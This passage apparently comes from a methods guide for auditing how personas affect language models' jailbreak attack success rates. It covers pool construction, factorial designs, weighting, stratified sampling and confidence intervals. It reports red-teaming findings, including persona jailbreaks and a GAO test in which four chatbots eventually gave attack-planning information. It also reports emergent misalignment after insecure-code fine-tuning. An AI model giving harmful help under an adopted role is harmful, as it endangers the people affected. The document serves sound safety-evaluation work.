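Experts can offer judgments that none of the automatic sources can. A clinician who treats eating disorders may worry more about a cheerful diet coach persona than about any villain persona, and members of a group that a persona describes can tell the auditor when the description is a caricature. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, which introduced a training method called PRISM, uses "expert persona" to mean a persona that describes an expert, rather than one written by an expert.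 Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all twelve of the paper's persona prompts.

Most audits will need personas from several sources, and the auditor should record where each one came from. Readers should be able to see, for example, that 200 office assistants came from the logs and six characters came from the experts.

### The 275 roles of the Assistant Axis study

Lu and colleagues wanted to know where a model's usual assistant character sits among all the characters it can play. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help write a list of 275 human and non-human roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. The same model wrote five system prompts for each role, each meant to bring out a different aspect of it.

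The researchers then put 240 questions to three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They chose questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how to view people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers dropped the last group. That made sense for a study of how models represent characters, but an auditor should keep those answers because they include refusals, and removing refusals would raise the ASR.

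To measure distance from the assistant, the researchers looked inside the models. While a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. Lu and colleagues averaged these over a role's answers to get one vector for the role. They did the same for the default assistant, using answers without a system prompt or with one that told the model to respond as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

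axis = average for the default assistant − average over all fully played roles

The projection of an answer's activations onto this axis measures how close the model is to its assistant character, with higher values meaning closer. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants tend to have high values, while ghosts, bards and leviathans tend to have low ones.

The axis also resembles the first principal component of the role vectors, which is the direction along which they vary most. At the middle layer of each model, the two had a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction. Roles had similar positions along this component in every pair of models, with correlations above 0.92. But one direction doesn't describe a role completely. Capturing 70% of the variation between roles took 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

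In the first turn of the two-turn safety test, the model received one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten unrelated questions. It then received one harmful question, and a judge labelled the answer. The 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions make about 1.2 million combinations. Harmful answers were more common after openings that took the model farther from its assistant character, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. They were very rare when the model had stayed close to that character.

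A correlation of that size means distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers between openings. Much of the rest probably depends on who the character is. An angel and a demon are at a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues also intervened on the axis directly, which is better evidence that it matters than a correlation is. Pushing a model's activations toward the assistant end during persona jailbreaks significantly reduced harmful answers. The model usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing, for instance by suggesting a boycott in place of sabotage, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed most of the improvement.

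### Using distance to spread a pool

An auditor can use distance to notice that a pool is lopsided. Suppose 300 candidates include 200 office jobs, which the model plays as slight variations on its usual self. The auditor runs each candidate on ten harmless questions, computes its average distance, and divides the range into five bands of equal width. If one band holds 200 candidates and another holds four, the auditor knows to look for more candidates for the second band. This takes 3,000 short answers and no harmful requests, so the auditor can do it before anyone knows which personas are dangerous.

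Each band should contain characters with different values and aims, as the angel and the demon show. The pool should also include the near bands, because distance leaves most of the variation in harm unexplained and many of the characters that businesses deploy are probably near the assistant end.

The method requires access to the model's activations, which an outside auditor of a commercial model rarely has. Roles line up so similarly across the three models that positions from an open model are a reasonable rough guide, though Lu and colleagues didn't test any closed models. The positions won't transfer exactly. The roles least like the default assistant included the fool, the zealot and the narcissist on Gemma and Llama, but the poet, the leviathan and the pirate on Qwen.

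### Separating what a persona prompt mixes together

One of the twelve PRISM personas is a "compliant" assistant. Its full prompt describes an accommodating character, tells the model to leave out warnings, and encourages it to join in fiction and role-play. Any of these could make refusals rarer, though the prompt still lets the model decline requests that involve clear real-world harm.

Persona prompts commonly mix six factors: the character, permission to break rules, a fictional frame, expertise that the character claims to have, the length of the text, and its wording. An auditor can separate them with a factorial design, writing each factor as its own sentence or block that can be added or removed without changing the rest, and then testing the combinations. The invented example below uses three of the six factors, and each cell gives one prompt's attack success rate (ASR) on the same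 requests.

| Added to the character | Plain assistant | Film villain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 8% |
| Permission to break rules | 6% | 27% |
| Story | 5% | 12% |
| Permission and story | 10% | 33% |

The villain alone adds five points, but an auditor who tested only the plain assistant and the complete villain prompt would see a rise from 3% to 33% and might attribute all 30 points to the villain.

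The average effect of a factor is the mean of the cells that have it minus the mean of the cells that don't. For permission, that is 19% − 7%, or 12 points. The most useful result in the table is that this effect depends on the persona. Permission adds an average of 4 points for the plain assistant and 20 for the villain, so the danger comes mostly from combining permission with the villain. Context-dependent effects like this, which also appear in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, are a good reason to test combinations rather than change one factor at a time.

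Six factors at two settings each give 64 possible prompts. A standard half-fraction uses 32 of them and can estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, provided that combinations of four or more factors have no additional effect. With 380 requests, that comes to 12,160 answers per character.Generating that many for every character in a large pool would be wasteful, but testing a handful of contrasting characters this way should show which factors matter enough to vary in the rest.

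### A role for the model and an identity for the user

A persona, as the term is used here, is a role given to the model, as in "You are a toxicologist." A user who writes "I am a toxicologist" is making a claim about their own identity, and the model can go on answering as itself. Both sentences introduce expertise, and auditors easily group them together. They call for different remedies, because a developer can verify who a customer is but has nothing to verify about a character. An auditor who also wants to test users' claims can make them a separate factor, with four conditions: neither, the role alone, the claim alone, and both.

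A government test shows how hard it is to separate the two afterwards. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It published its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, that November. The consultant Markus Brinsa writes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) that the investigators, acting as users, took on undercover identities designed to look like ordinary people who knew little about AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* also lists role-play among the report's techniques and, separately, making a harmful request look legitimate.

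All four platforms triggered safeguards but eventually gave the investigators information that GAO considered usable for an attack. GAO withheld its prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether role-play, a disguised request or plain persistence got the information. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each of two scenarios, and agreed that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing platforms. The tests are strong evidence that determined users could get past the safeguards that spring, but they don't show how much a persona helps.

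A pool built entirely from published texts may be inadequate. By Brinsa's account, the investigators started with prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. The investigators succeeded only after they began to improvise.

### Removing near-duplicates

A pool from several sources will contain the same character many times. Even the 275 roles include a teacher, a tutor and an instructor; a ghost and a wraith; and a hive and a swarm. If the auditor later averages over the pool, each repeat gives that kind of character more weight in the average.

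Software can find prompts that are identical apart from capitals and punctuation. For looser matches, an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, can score how similar two prompts are. People should then read the pairs that score above some cut-off and decide whether they describe the same character. The auditor keeps one text per character and saves the others as paraphrases, along with a count of the copies. In deployment logs, that count measures the character's popularity, which the auditor will need when setting weights.

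Similarly worded personas can have different effects. Changing "careful" to "careless" in a 50-word prompt leaves 49 words the same. In the running example, two personas with the same traits (Machiavellianism and narcissism) differ widely in effect, and two very different ones (high neuroticism and the Dark Triad composite) tie.

Equal rates don't make two personas duplicates either, since they may fail on different requests. A better measure of shared effect is the overlap between their failures:

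overlap = requests answered unsafely under both personas ÷ requests answered unsafely under at least one

In the earlier invented grid of six requests, the careless person and the film villain each failed on two requests and shared one failure, so their overlap is one in three. An overlap near 1 in a pilot test suggests that writing more variants of that character isn't worth the time.

The auditor shouldn't use such results to delete personas from the pool, though. The overlap may be different on the next model, and anyone who merges "duplicates" after seeing the scores can change the verdict. For example, a developer could plausibly argue that the four Dark Triad personas are really one and keep only the composite, which would lower the running example's mean ASR from 17.3% to 15.7%.

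### Control conditions

Some models' software inserts a default system prompt when the user doesn't supply one, so a "no persona" baseline can mean either that default or a deliberately empty prompt. The PRISM paper tested both. On JailbreakBench, Qwen2.5-7B refused 55.7% of attacks with its default prompt and 53.2% with an empty one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 19.0% and 15.2%. These differences are only two and three prompts out of 79, but an auditor who doesn't say which baseline they used could have picked the more flattering one.

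A neutral persona, like the mild assistant in the running example, is a separate control from the empty prompt. It gives the model an unremarkable character description, so comparing the two shows the effect of having a description at all.

The audit needs a control for prompt length because added text can change a model's behaviour whatever it is about. In the PRISM paper, models trained to reason step by step gave better answers on reasoning, coding and science questions under every persona, relevant or not, and the researchers attribute most of the gain to the longer prompt. Those tests measured answer quality rather than safety, but prompt length could also affect refusals. The control can be a text that is as long as the persona prompt but describes no character, such as instructions for formatting dates and headings. If a 150-word villain persona raises the ASR by 12 points and 150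 words about formatting raise it by 9, most of the increase is not due to the persona.

The control has to match the delivery method too. Li and colleagues also conveyed personas through five harmless example dialogues, and ran similar dialogues without a persona as a check. The attack success rate was 2.8%, against 3.3% at baseline. They took this as confirmation that harmless examples alone make the model safer. That may be right, but the difference is about two answers out of 380 requests.

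Paraphrases show how much of a result depends on wording. Suppose five paraphrases of a careless character have ASRs of 29%, 33%, 38%, 41% and 44%. If the auditor tested this character and another in only one wording each, a five-point gap between them would be almost no evidence of which is more dangerous. The five prompts per role in the Assistant Axis study wouldn't quite work as paraphrases, because they emphasise different aspects of the role. A second person should check that the paraphrases haven't added permission, expertise or a new motive.

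### Personas that make a model safer

The twelve PRISM personas include the "Safety Monitor" mentioned earlier, whose full prompt describes a specialist in recognising harmful requests. It raised refusals on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals on 79 attack prompts. The tested model judged whether its own answers were refusals, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

The researchers tried the persona at three lengths. The full version, about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), gained 17.7 points, while a label that only called the model a safety monitor gained 8.9, about half as much. The rest of the improvement could come from the extra length or from the longer text's instructions, which include weighing the risks of each request and holding firm against harmful ones. Testing a prompt with those instructions but no character would help separate the two explanations.

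A protective persona seems to help only if the model already has some refusal training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the persona matched to safety tasks raised the refusal rate from 19.0% to 29.1%. Two models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 refused none of the JailbreakBench attacks, with or without a persona.

Such personas can make an average misleading. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average refusal rate over all twelve personas was 53.2%, the same as with an empty system prompt. An auditor who reported only that average would conclude that personas have no effect on this model. If that average includes the Safety Monitor's 70.9%, the other eleven personas average about 51.6%, slightly worse than no persona.

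A small change to the pool can reverse this result. If the auditor replaces two of the eleven other personas with near-copies of the Safety Monitor, and the remaining nine still average 51.6%, the pool's average rises to 56.4%. Personas then appear to make the model safer, even though those nine, three quarters of the pool, make it less safe on average.

The pool should include protective personas when the population does. It often will, since a company that builds a homework helper has good reason to tell it to be careful. Before anyone sees the results, the auditor should use the wording of the prompts to assign these personas to their own stratum, a group with its own weight in the final score. A reader can then recompute the average without them.

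## Weighting personas and drawing the sample

An auditor who reports an average ASR across personas has given each persona a weight, even if only implicitly. In the running example, the neutral baseline has an ASR of 3.3% and the 24 personas average 17.3%. Suppose the auditor gives the baseline 90% of the weight, because most customers leave the assistant as it is, and splits the other 10% equally among the personas. The weighted average is then 4.7%. If the baseline gets half the weight and the personas together get the other half, it is 10.3%. With the illustrative threshold of 10%, the model passes in the first case and fails in the second, even though its answers are the same. The verdict changes once the personas hold about 48% of the weight, so readers need to know the weights to interpret the average.

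### Where the weights can come from

Equal weights are the usual default. They need no usage data, anyone can check them, and a developer can't adjust them after seeing the results. But they let whoever wrote the list of personas determine how much each type counts. The Dark Triad gets a sixth of the weight in the running example only because Li and colleagues wrote four such prompts. "Equal" can also mean equal weight per tier rather than per persona. The study sorts its personas into three tiers (single traits, combined traits and the Dark Triad), and giving each tier a third of the weight raises the mean from 17.3% to 19.7%.

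Weighting personas by how often they are used suits a company that wants to know how often its model will fail in service, but usage varies widely between services. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations. According to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, only 0.4% of messages involve games or role-play. *State of AI* (2026) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and found creative role-play unexpectedly popular. A summary by Empirical Economics of AI puts role-play at 52% of open-source model use there.

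If all role-play were spread evenly over the 24 personas and everything else ran on the neutral baseline, the running example would score 3.4% with ChatGPT's share and 10.6% with OpenRouter's. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because ChatGPT's is a share of messages and OpenRouter's is a share of tokens, and a role-play session probably runs longer than a question about a recipe. Neither share measures how much traffic involves a persona. A bank's chatbot with a name and a cheerful manner has a persona, but its traffic would look like information seeking.

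Weighting personas by how often they are used can also be wrong. ASR is measured over harmful requests, so each persona's weight should be its share of those requests. Suppose personas account for 10% of use, but the people who use them send harmful requests at five times the rate of other users. Personas then receive 36% of the harmful requests, and the ASR is 8.3% rather than the 4.7% that weighting by use would give.

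Weighting by severity gives more influence to failures that would do more harm, whereas an ordinary ASR counts all failures equally. But severity depends more on the request than on the persona, and people will disagree about the weights. For the low-conscientiousness persona, an auditor who weights cybersecurity (60.0%) three times as heavily as bias (26.0%) gets a combined 51.5%, while one who does the reverse gets 34.5%. The result is also no longer a share of requests, so readers can't compare it with an ordinary ASR. It is probably better to leave severity out of the persona weights and report the most serious domains separately.

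Attackers choose personas differently from customers. An attacker who has seen the table will use low conscientiousness every time and succeed on 41.4% of requests. One who chooses by name might stick to the Dark Triad and average 29.4%. If personas spread by word of mouth, so that people use each one in proportion to how often it works, the average is 25.2%. Weighting personas by attackers' likely choices makes sense for a public chat service, but it requires guessing those choices, and the guess goes out of date because attackers change personas when a developer blocks a popular one.

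| Weighting of the running example | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.4% on the personas, the rest on the baseline | 3.4% |
| 10% on the personas, the rest on the baseline | 4.7% |
| 50% on the personas, the rest on the baseline | 10.3% |
| 52% on the personas, the rest on the baseline | 10.6% |
| 24 personas equally | 17.3% |
| Three tiers equally | 19.7% |
| Personas in proportion to their success | 25.2% |
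| The four Dark Triad personas equally | 29.4% |
| Only the worst persona | 41.4% |

For a product with usable logs, the best starting point is to weight personas by frequency and correct for where harmful requests come from. An auditor without logs can use equal weights, provided the report also gives each stratum's ASR so readers can apply their own. Either way, the auditor has to fix the weights before seeing results.

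### Simple random sampling

If a pool holds more personas than the auditor can test, the auditor tests a sample. For a simple random sample, the auditor freezes the list, numbers the personas, draws as many as the budget allows without repeats, and averages their ASRs. The seed for the random draw should come from something nobody involved controls, such as a lottery result published after the list is frozen, because someone who can try a thousand seeds can choose the sample almost as freely as by hand.

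The average ASR of five personas drawn at random from the running example would typically differ from 17.3% by about 4.7 points, its standard error. (Here and below, each persona's measured ASR is treated as exact.) That estimate is imprecise but unbiased. The chance of drawing the favourable set of five that let the first auditor pass this model is 1 in 42,504.

The plain average is right only if every persona has the same weight and the same chance of selection. When either differs, the auditor can use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians developed for this purpose:

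estimate = Σ over the drawn personas (weight × ASR ÷ chance of being drawn)

A persona with one chance in ten of selection counts ten times over, because it stands for the similar ones that the draw missed.

### Stratified sampling

Random draws can miss a small group altogether. A sample of five from the 24 personas has a 36% chance of including no Dark Triad persona. Stratified sampling rules this out by dividing the pool into strata and drawing at random within each one. The auditor then averages the ASRs within each stratum and combines the averages using the strata's weights:

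estimate = Σ (W × m)

variance = Σ (W² × (1 − n ÷ N) × S² ÷ n)

Here W is a stratum's weight, m is the average ASR of the personas drawn from it, n is the number drawn and N is the number in the stratum. S is the standard deviation of ASR among the stratum's personas. The factor 1 − n ÷ N falls to zero when the auditor tests the whole stratum, because no sampling error remains. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

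The simplest way to divide the draws is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum draws in proportion to its size. The most precise way is Neyman allocation, which makes n proportional to W × S. A large stratum gets more draws because it affects the average more, and a varied one gets more because a few of its members are a poor guide to the rest. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) also gives a version for unequal costs, which divides W × S by the square root of the cost per draw. If villains cost four times as much to test because people have to label their answers, their stratum should get half as many draws as it otherwise would.

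The table divides twelve draws among the three tiers of the running example.

| Tier | Personas | Mean ASR | Spread | Proportional draws | Neyman draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single traits | 10 | 14.6% | 0.127 | 5 | 6 |
| Combined traits | 10 | 15.2% | 0.107 | 5 | 5 |
| Dark Triad | 4 | 29.4% | 0.049 | 2 | 1 |

A simple random sample of twelve personas has a standard error of 2.4 points. Proportional allocation reduces it to 2.2 and Neyman allocation to 2.1. Proportional allocation is still the better choice here, because Neyman allocation tests only one Dark Triad persona, which is too few to measure a spread.

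Stratifying gains so little here because the tiers are poor strata. The single-trait tier contains both the safest persona (2.7%) and the most dangerous (41.4%), and its mean is almost the same as the combined-trait tier's. Sorting the personas by conscientiousness works much better. Twelve draws, with five from the low group, five from the moderate group and two from the high group, give a standard error of 1.7 points. A simple random sample would need 16 personas to do as well. It's easy to pick a good dividing line after seeing the results, though. An auditor who picks a bad one beforehand loses some precision, but the estimate remains unbiased (right on average over repeated draws).

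These standard errors apply only to random draws from the list of 24. Li and colleagues designed the tiers and wrote personas to fill them, so no sampling formula can generalize the 17.3% to the characters people use.

Good strata put personas with similar ASRs together, so the auditor needs to predict ASR before testing. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, studied the same problem for image classifiers. They grouped images by how likely the classifier was to get them right, according to its own confidence or a stronger model's. This generally gave more precise estimates than grouping by image features. With the stronger model's predictions, the gain over simple random sampling ranged from nothing on some tasks to about tenfold on others. For personas, the prediction could come from an earlier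 version of the model or from a few trial requests.

### When the auditor has to guess the spreads

Neyman allocation needs the spread of each stratum, which the auditor doesn't know before the audit. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) calls the method impractical for this reason and uses it only as an ideal to compare other methods against.

A small pilot may not solve the problem. Suppose the auditor tests two personas from the single-trait tier and draws high conscientiousness (5.4%) and high extraversion (5.6%). The tier's estimated spread is then 0.001, but its true spread is 0.127. Even with the correct spreads for the other two tiers, Neyman allocation would give this tier about 1% of the draws, although it contains the worst persona in the pool. Six of the 45 possible pairs in the tier differ by less than a percentage point, so a draw like this isn't very unlikely.

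Fogliato and colleagues saw this with real data. When they estimated the spreads from the classifier's raw confidence, Neyman allocation was sometimes less precise than simple random sampling. They recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only where the predictions are well calibrated.

Morikawa and colleagues' method draws a plausible value for each stratum's spread instead of relying on a single guess, and allows a wide range where it has few observations. It takes the next observation from the stratum where the drawn value implies the largest reduction in variance, then updates its estimates and repeats. A stratum that looked uniform in the pilot can therefore still be sampled again. In a test on a dataset of online comments, the method's mean squared error was within about 8% of what would have been possible had the true spreads been known, and 7–14% lower than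 with equal numbers from each stratum. Rules based on a small pilot could do more than ten times worse. An audit of a few dozen personas probably doesn't need this method, since proportional allocation with at least two personas per stratum gets most of the benefit.

### Choosing personas for variety

Diversity-based sampling chooses personas that differ from one another as much as possible. A common method is k-medoids. The auditor first measures the distance between every pair of personas, for instance from their wording or from the answers the model gives under them. The algorithm then looks for a chosen number of personas, called medoids, that minimize the total distance from each persona to its nearest medoid. Each medoid is a persona from the pool, so the auditor can test it, whereas the average of a cluster may not correspond to any persona.

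Medoids give good coverage, but their unweighted average can be far from the pool's mean. For example, suppose a pool has 80 office assistants with a mean ASR of 4%, 15 fictional heroes with 20% and five villains with 50%. The pool's mean is 8.7%, but an auditor who tests one typical member of each group and averages the three results gets 24.7%, because the five villains count as much as the 80 assistants.

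Weighting each medoid by the size of its cluster removes most of the error. Some remains because a medoid is the most central member of its cluster, and the cluster's mean ASR may depend on unusual members. In the single-trait tier of the running example, the median persona has an ASR of about 10.7%, but a few with high ASRs pull the mean up to 14.6%. If the central office assistant in the invented pool fails on 2% of requests instead of 4%, the weighted estimate is 7.1%. The auditor also can't calculate a standard error for this estimate, because the personas weren't drawn at random. Using the clusters as strata and drawing at random within each one keeps the variety and makes the weighted average unbiased.

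In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) measured how far apart system prompts are by comparing the answers they produce. They had a language model write 100 system prompts in six categories, such as safety rules, tone, and roles or characters. They then ran Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model, on 2,622 requests with each prompt. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across the prompts. Both figures are probably too high, because the study's main judge counted almost any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and the requests included a harmless control group. But the choice of system prompt still changed the model's behaviour a great deal.

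To see whether a short test could replace the full one, Helm and colleagues drew a few requests at random and collected each configuration's answers. They used an embedding model to measure the distance between two system prompts as the overall difference between their answers to the same requests. The method predicts a new prompt's ASR from its position among prompts already tested in full, and combines that prediction with the prompt's ASR on the few requests.

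The researchers also checked how well the predictions identified the most susceptible quarter of the prompts. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, on which perfect detection scores 1 and random guessing about 0.25. The combined method scored 0.62 with five requests, 0.73 with ten and 0.86 with 50. Five requests are therefore enough for a rough sorting, and 50 give a fairly good one with about 2% of the requests in a full test. The method reduces testing only for new prompts, because it needs a set of fully tested ones to compare them with. An auditor could use such predictions to form strata, but shouldn't report them as results.

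Helm and colleagues used medoids to develop defences, not to make that prediction. Each defence was one example of a refused attack, placed before the user's request. They found the best example for each of 21 system prompts, 11 chosen by k-medoids and 10 at random, and tested these examples on 55 other system prompts. Using the example from the nearest of the 21 lowered ASR by only one percentage point more than using the example from a random one, perhaps because ten of the 21 had the same best example.

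The evidence for medoids was stronger when the researchers applied the same procedure to 82 different models. Sets of two to five models chosen by k-medoids supplied better defences than random sets. Three medoids together achieved at least 93% of the reduction in ASR that came from using all 23 development models. This is good evidence that medoids cover a varied population, but the study didn't test whether their average ASR matches the population's.

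### Personas picked by hand

Sometimes the auditor already knows that a persona matters, because a customer has complained about it or an expert has named it. It makes sense to include that persona deliberately rather than leave it to chance. But adding it to a random sample and averaging all the results together gives it too much weight.

An auditor who wants to guarantee that certain personas are tested can put them in a separate stratum and test all of them, as survey statisticians do. If the pool holds 200 equally weighted personas and the auditor insists on five, those five form a stratum with 2.5% of the weight. The auditor samples at random from the other 195, which together carry the remaining 97.5%. The five then affect the average only in proportion to their number, and the auditor can still report their ASRs separately. If the auditor picks the entire sample by hand, the results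 describe only the personas in it.

### Reporting for a different mix of personas

An auditor may have drawn personas from one population and need a result for another, such as when a company takes a model it tested for office software and puts it into a game. Importance weights can adjust the old results without new tests. Each persona's weight is the ratio of two shares:

w = share of this kind of persona in the new population ÷ its share in the population the auditor drew from

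estimate = Σ (w × ASR) ÷ Σ w

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to build sets of personas that resemble the human population. The researchers had a language model answer a Big Five questionnaire as personas from six public collections, and compared its answers with those of a million people. None of the six collections matched well, so an auditor can't assume that a random draw from one represents people in general. To correct their own pool, the researchers estimated how common each pattern of answers was among people and among their personas, divided the first estimate by the second, and kept the 70% of personas with the highest ratios for further sampling.

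That works for social simulation, but an auditor should keep the low-ratio personas and give them small weights, because a rare character can still be dangerous. Hu and colleagues also removed harmful posts from the social media text behind their personas, which probably removed some of the characters a safety audit needs. The human population is also seldom the right target, because customers don't choose characters for an assistant in proportion to the personalities of real people.

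Importance weights can leave most of the estimate resting on a few personas. A standard warning sign is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted personas that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

Suppose the auditor drew 40 personas from office software, where 90% are assistants and 10% are villains, and got 36 assistants and four villains. In the new game, 30% are assistants and 70% are villains. Each assistant gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, and each villain gets 0.7 ÷ 0.1, or 7. The weights add up to 40 and their squares to 200, so the effective sample size is 40² ÷ 200 = 8. The sample gives the auditor about as much information on the game as eight personas drawn from the game itself would.

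If the assistants' ASRs average 4% and the villains' are 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, the estimate for the game is 22.2%, compared with 6.6% for the original sample. Replacing the 50% villain with another 10% one would lower the estimate to 15.2%, so a single persona out of 40 can move the result by seven points. Capping the largest weights would make the estimate steadier but would also pull it back toward the office figure, so testing twenty more villains would be a better use of the auditor's time.

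Reweighting also can't add a kind of persona that had no chance of being selected. If the game has ghosts and the office software had none, the ratio for ghosts divides by zero, so the auditor has to test some ghost personas.

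## How many personas to test and how to state the uncertainty

The sampling formulas so far treat each persona's ASR as exact and account only for chance in which personas were sampled. An audit's result also depends on which requests it used and on randomness in the model's answers. A confidence interval can easily be far too narrow if the auditor uses the number of answers as the sample size instead of the number of personas.

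### Why 27,000 answers can count as 240

Li and colleagues ran about 380 requests three times under each of 24 personas, for roughly 27,000 answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the mean ASR of 17.3% would run from 16.9% to 17.8%.

Answers under the same persona resemble one another, so putting 1,000 requests to each of 24 personas doesn't produce 24,000 independent answers. Once the low-conscientiousness persona has failed on about 40% of 300 requests, 80 more will mostly confirm what the auditor already knows about that persona and add nothing about the next one.

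Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between groups, which here are personas. In the running example it is about 0.10. That looks small, but each persona gave 1,140 answers, and the loss grows with the size of the group:

design effect = 1 + (answers per persona − 1) × intraclass correlation

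The design effect is about 114, so the 27,000 answers provide roughly as much evidence about a wider population of personas as one answer from each of 240 different personas would.

### Four sources of variation

Suppose the auditor draws P personas and Q requests at random, tests every combination, and runs each one R times. The variance of the mean ASR is then:

variance = σ²_persona ÷ P + σ²_request ÷ Q + σ²_interaction ÷ (P × Q) + σ²_repeat ÷ (P × Q × R)

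Each σ² is one source's contribution to the variance of a single answer. The last column gives values for the running example.

| Term | What it captures | What reduces it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Some personas are more dangerous on average | More personas | 0.014 |
| Request | Some requests succeed more often on average | More requests | 0.06 |
| Interaction | Particular personas fail on particular requests | More personas or requests | 0.06 |
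| Repeat | The same persona and request get a different label when run again | More personas, requests or repeats | 0.009 |

The values in the table come from published figures and one assumption. A single answer is either unsafe or safe, so its total variance is 0.173 × 0.827, or 0.143. The persona term is the square of 0.119, the standard deviation of the 24 ASRs. Li and colleagues report a variance of 0.00018 between runs of the same condition (one persona on one domain), and the repeat term is that variance multiplied by the about 50 requests in a condition. The remaining 0.12 comes from requests and interaction together. The published averages can't separate the two, so the table assumes an even split.

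With these values, the standard error of the mean is 2.7 points. Doubling the personas to 48 lowers it to 2.1, and doubling the requests to 760 lowers it to 2.6. Doubling the runs from three to six leaves it at 2.7. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds the same pattern in benchmarks that AI judges score. When a system's score depends on which judge grades it, that part of the error falls only with more judges, not with more test items.

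Fixed choices such as the temperature setting and the scoring method don't belong in the formula. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates them from sources of error that shrink with more sampling. Testing more personas at temperature zero doesn't show how the model behaves at other temperatures, so the auditor should report results at other settings beside the main one.

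### Several intervals for one average

Li and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16% to 18% for the running example. They calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the average varies. The data were 576 conditions, each a combination of persona, domain and run. Treating these as separate draws ignores that each persona appears in 24 of them.

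The right interval depends on what the auditor imagines doing again:

| What changes next time | 95% interval for the mean ASR |
|---|---|
| Only the runs | 17.2% to 17.4% |
| The requests, with the same 24 personas | about 15% to 20% |
| The personas, with the same requests | about 12% to 22% |
| Both the personas and the requests | about 12% to 23% |

The published interval is more than wide enough for the first row, so it can support the statement that these 24 personas average about 17% on these requests. It is far too narrow to support a claim about other personas.

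The third row treats the 24 personas as a random sample. They weren't chosen randomly, so the interval shows only how precise the estimate would be from a random sample of the same size and spread. The standard error is 0.119 ÷ √24, or 2.4 percentage points, and for 24 observations the 95% interval extends 2.07 standard errors each way. If the pass mark were 10%, the model would still fail clearly, but at 15% the result would be undecided. A random sample of only five personas with this mean and spread would give an interval from about 3% to 32%, which includes both pass marks.

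To bootstrap the third row correctly, the auditor draws whole personas, keeping each persona's answers together. If the audit used strata, the auditor should draw separately within each stratum. Either method needs some caution with small samples. As *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) notes, Bowyer and colleagues showed in 2025 that intervals based on the usual normal approximation fail on small benchmarks.

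To estimate the persona gap, the auditor should subtract the baseline result from the persona's result on each request, then average the differences. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends paired differences like these whenever conditions share the same items. In the running example, the gap is 14 points, with an interval of about 9 to 19 if the auditor treats the personas as a random sample and the requests as fixed.

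### How much personas differ, and how stable that is

No study seems to have published all four terms for refusals under a large random sample of personas. The closest evidence on the persona and repeat terms comes from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), which tested four model families before and after fine-tuning them on code with security holes. Such fine-tuning is known to make models misbehave on unrelated tasks. The models answered each question in a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times as each of 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants.

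After that training, the standard deviation between personas' average answers grew by 70% on average across the four families. Repeated answers from the same persona also became less stable. The study's stability score, which is the inverse of the typical standard deviation between repeats, fell by 75%, so that standard deviation roughly quadrupled. Fine-tuning on secure code lowered the score by 60%, which means much of the instability came from fine-tuning itself.

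The study used ratings of moral statements, and a persona's moral opinions may vary much more or less than its refusals do. Still, the study is a good reason not to plan an audit of a fine-tuned model with variance figures from the original model. If the spread in ASR also grew by 70%, the auditor would need nearly three times as many personas for the same precision.

Costa and Vicente compute their standard errors by resampling both personas and repeats, but not the 30 questions, so the errors apply only to that questionnaire. Likewise, if an audit resampled only its personas, its standard errors would apply only to the requests it tested.

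### How much wording matters

The formula has no separate term for wording. If each persona appears in only one wording, the persona term already includes the effect of that wording, and drawing more personas averages it out. The same is true of requests. However, testing a claim about one named persona requires paraphrases of that persona, as in the earlier example of the careless character.

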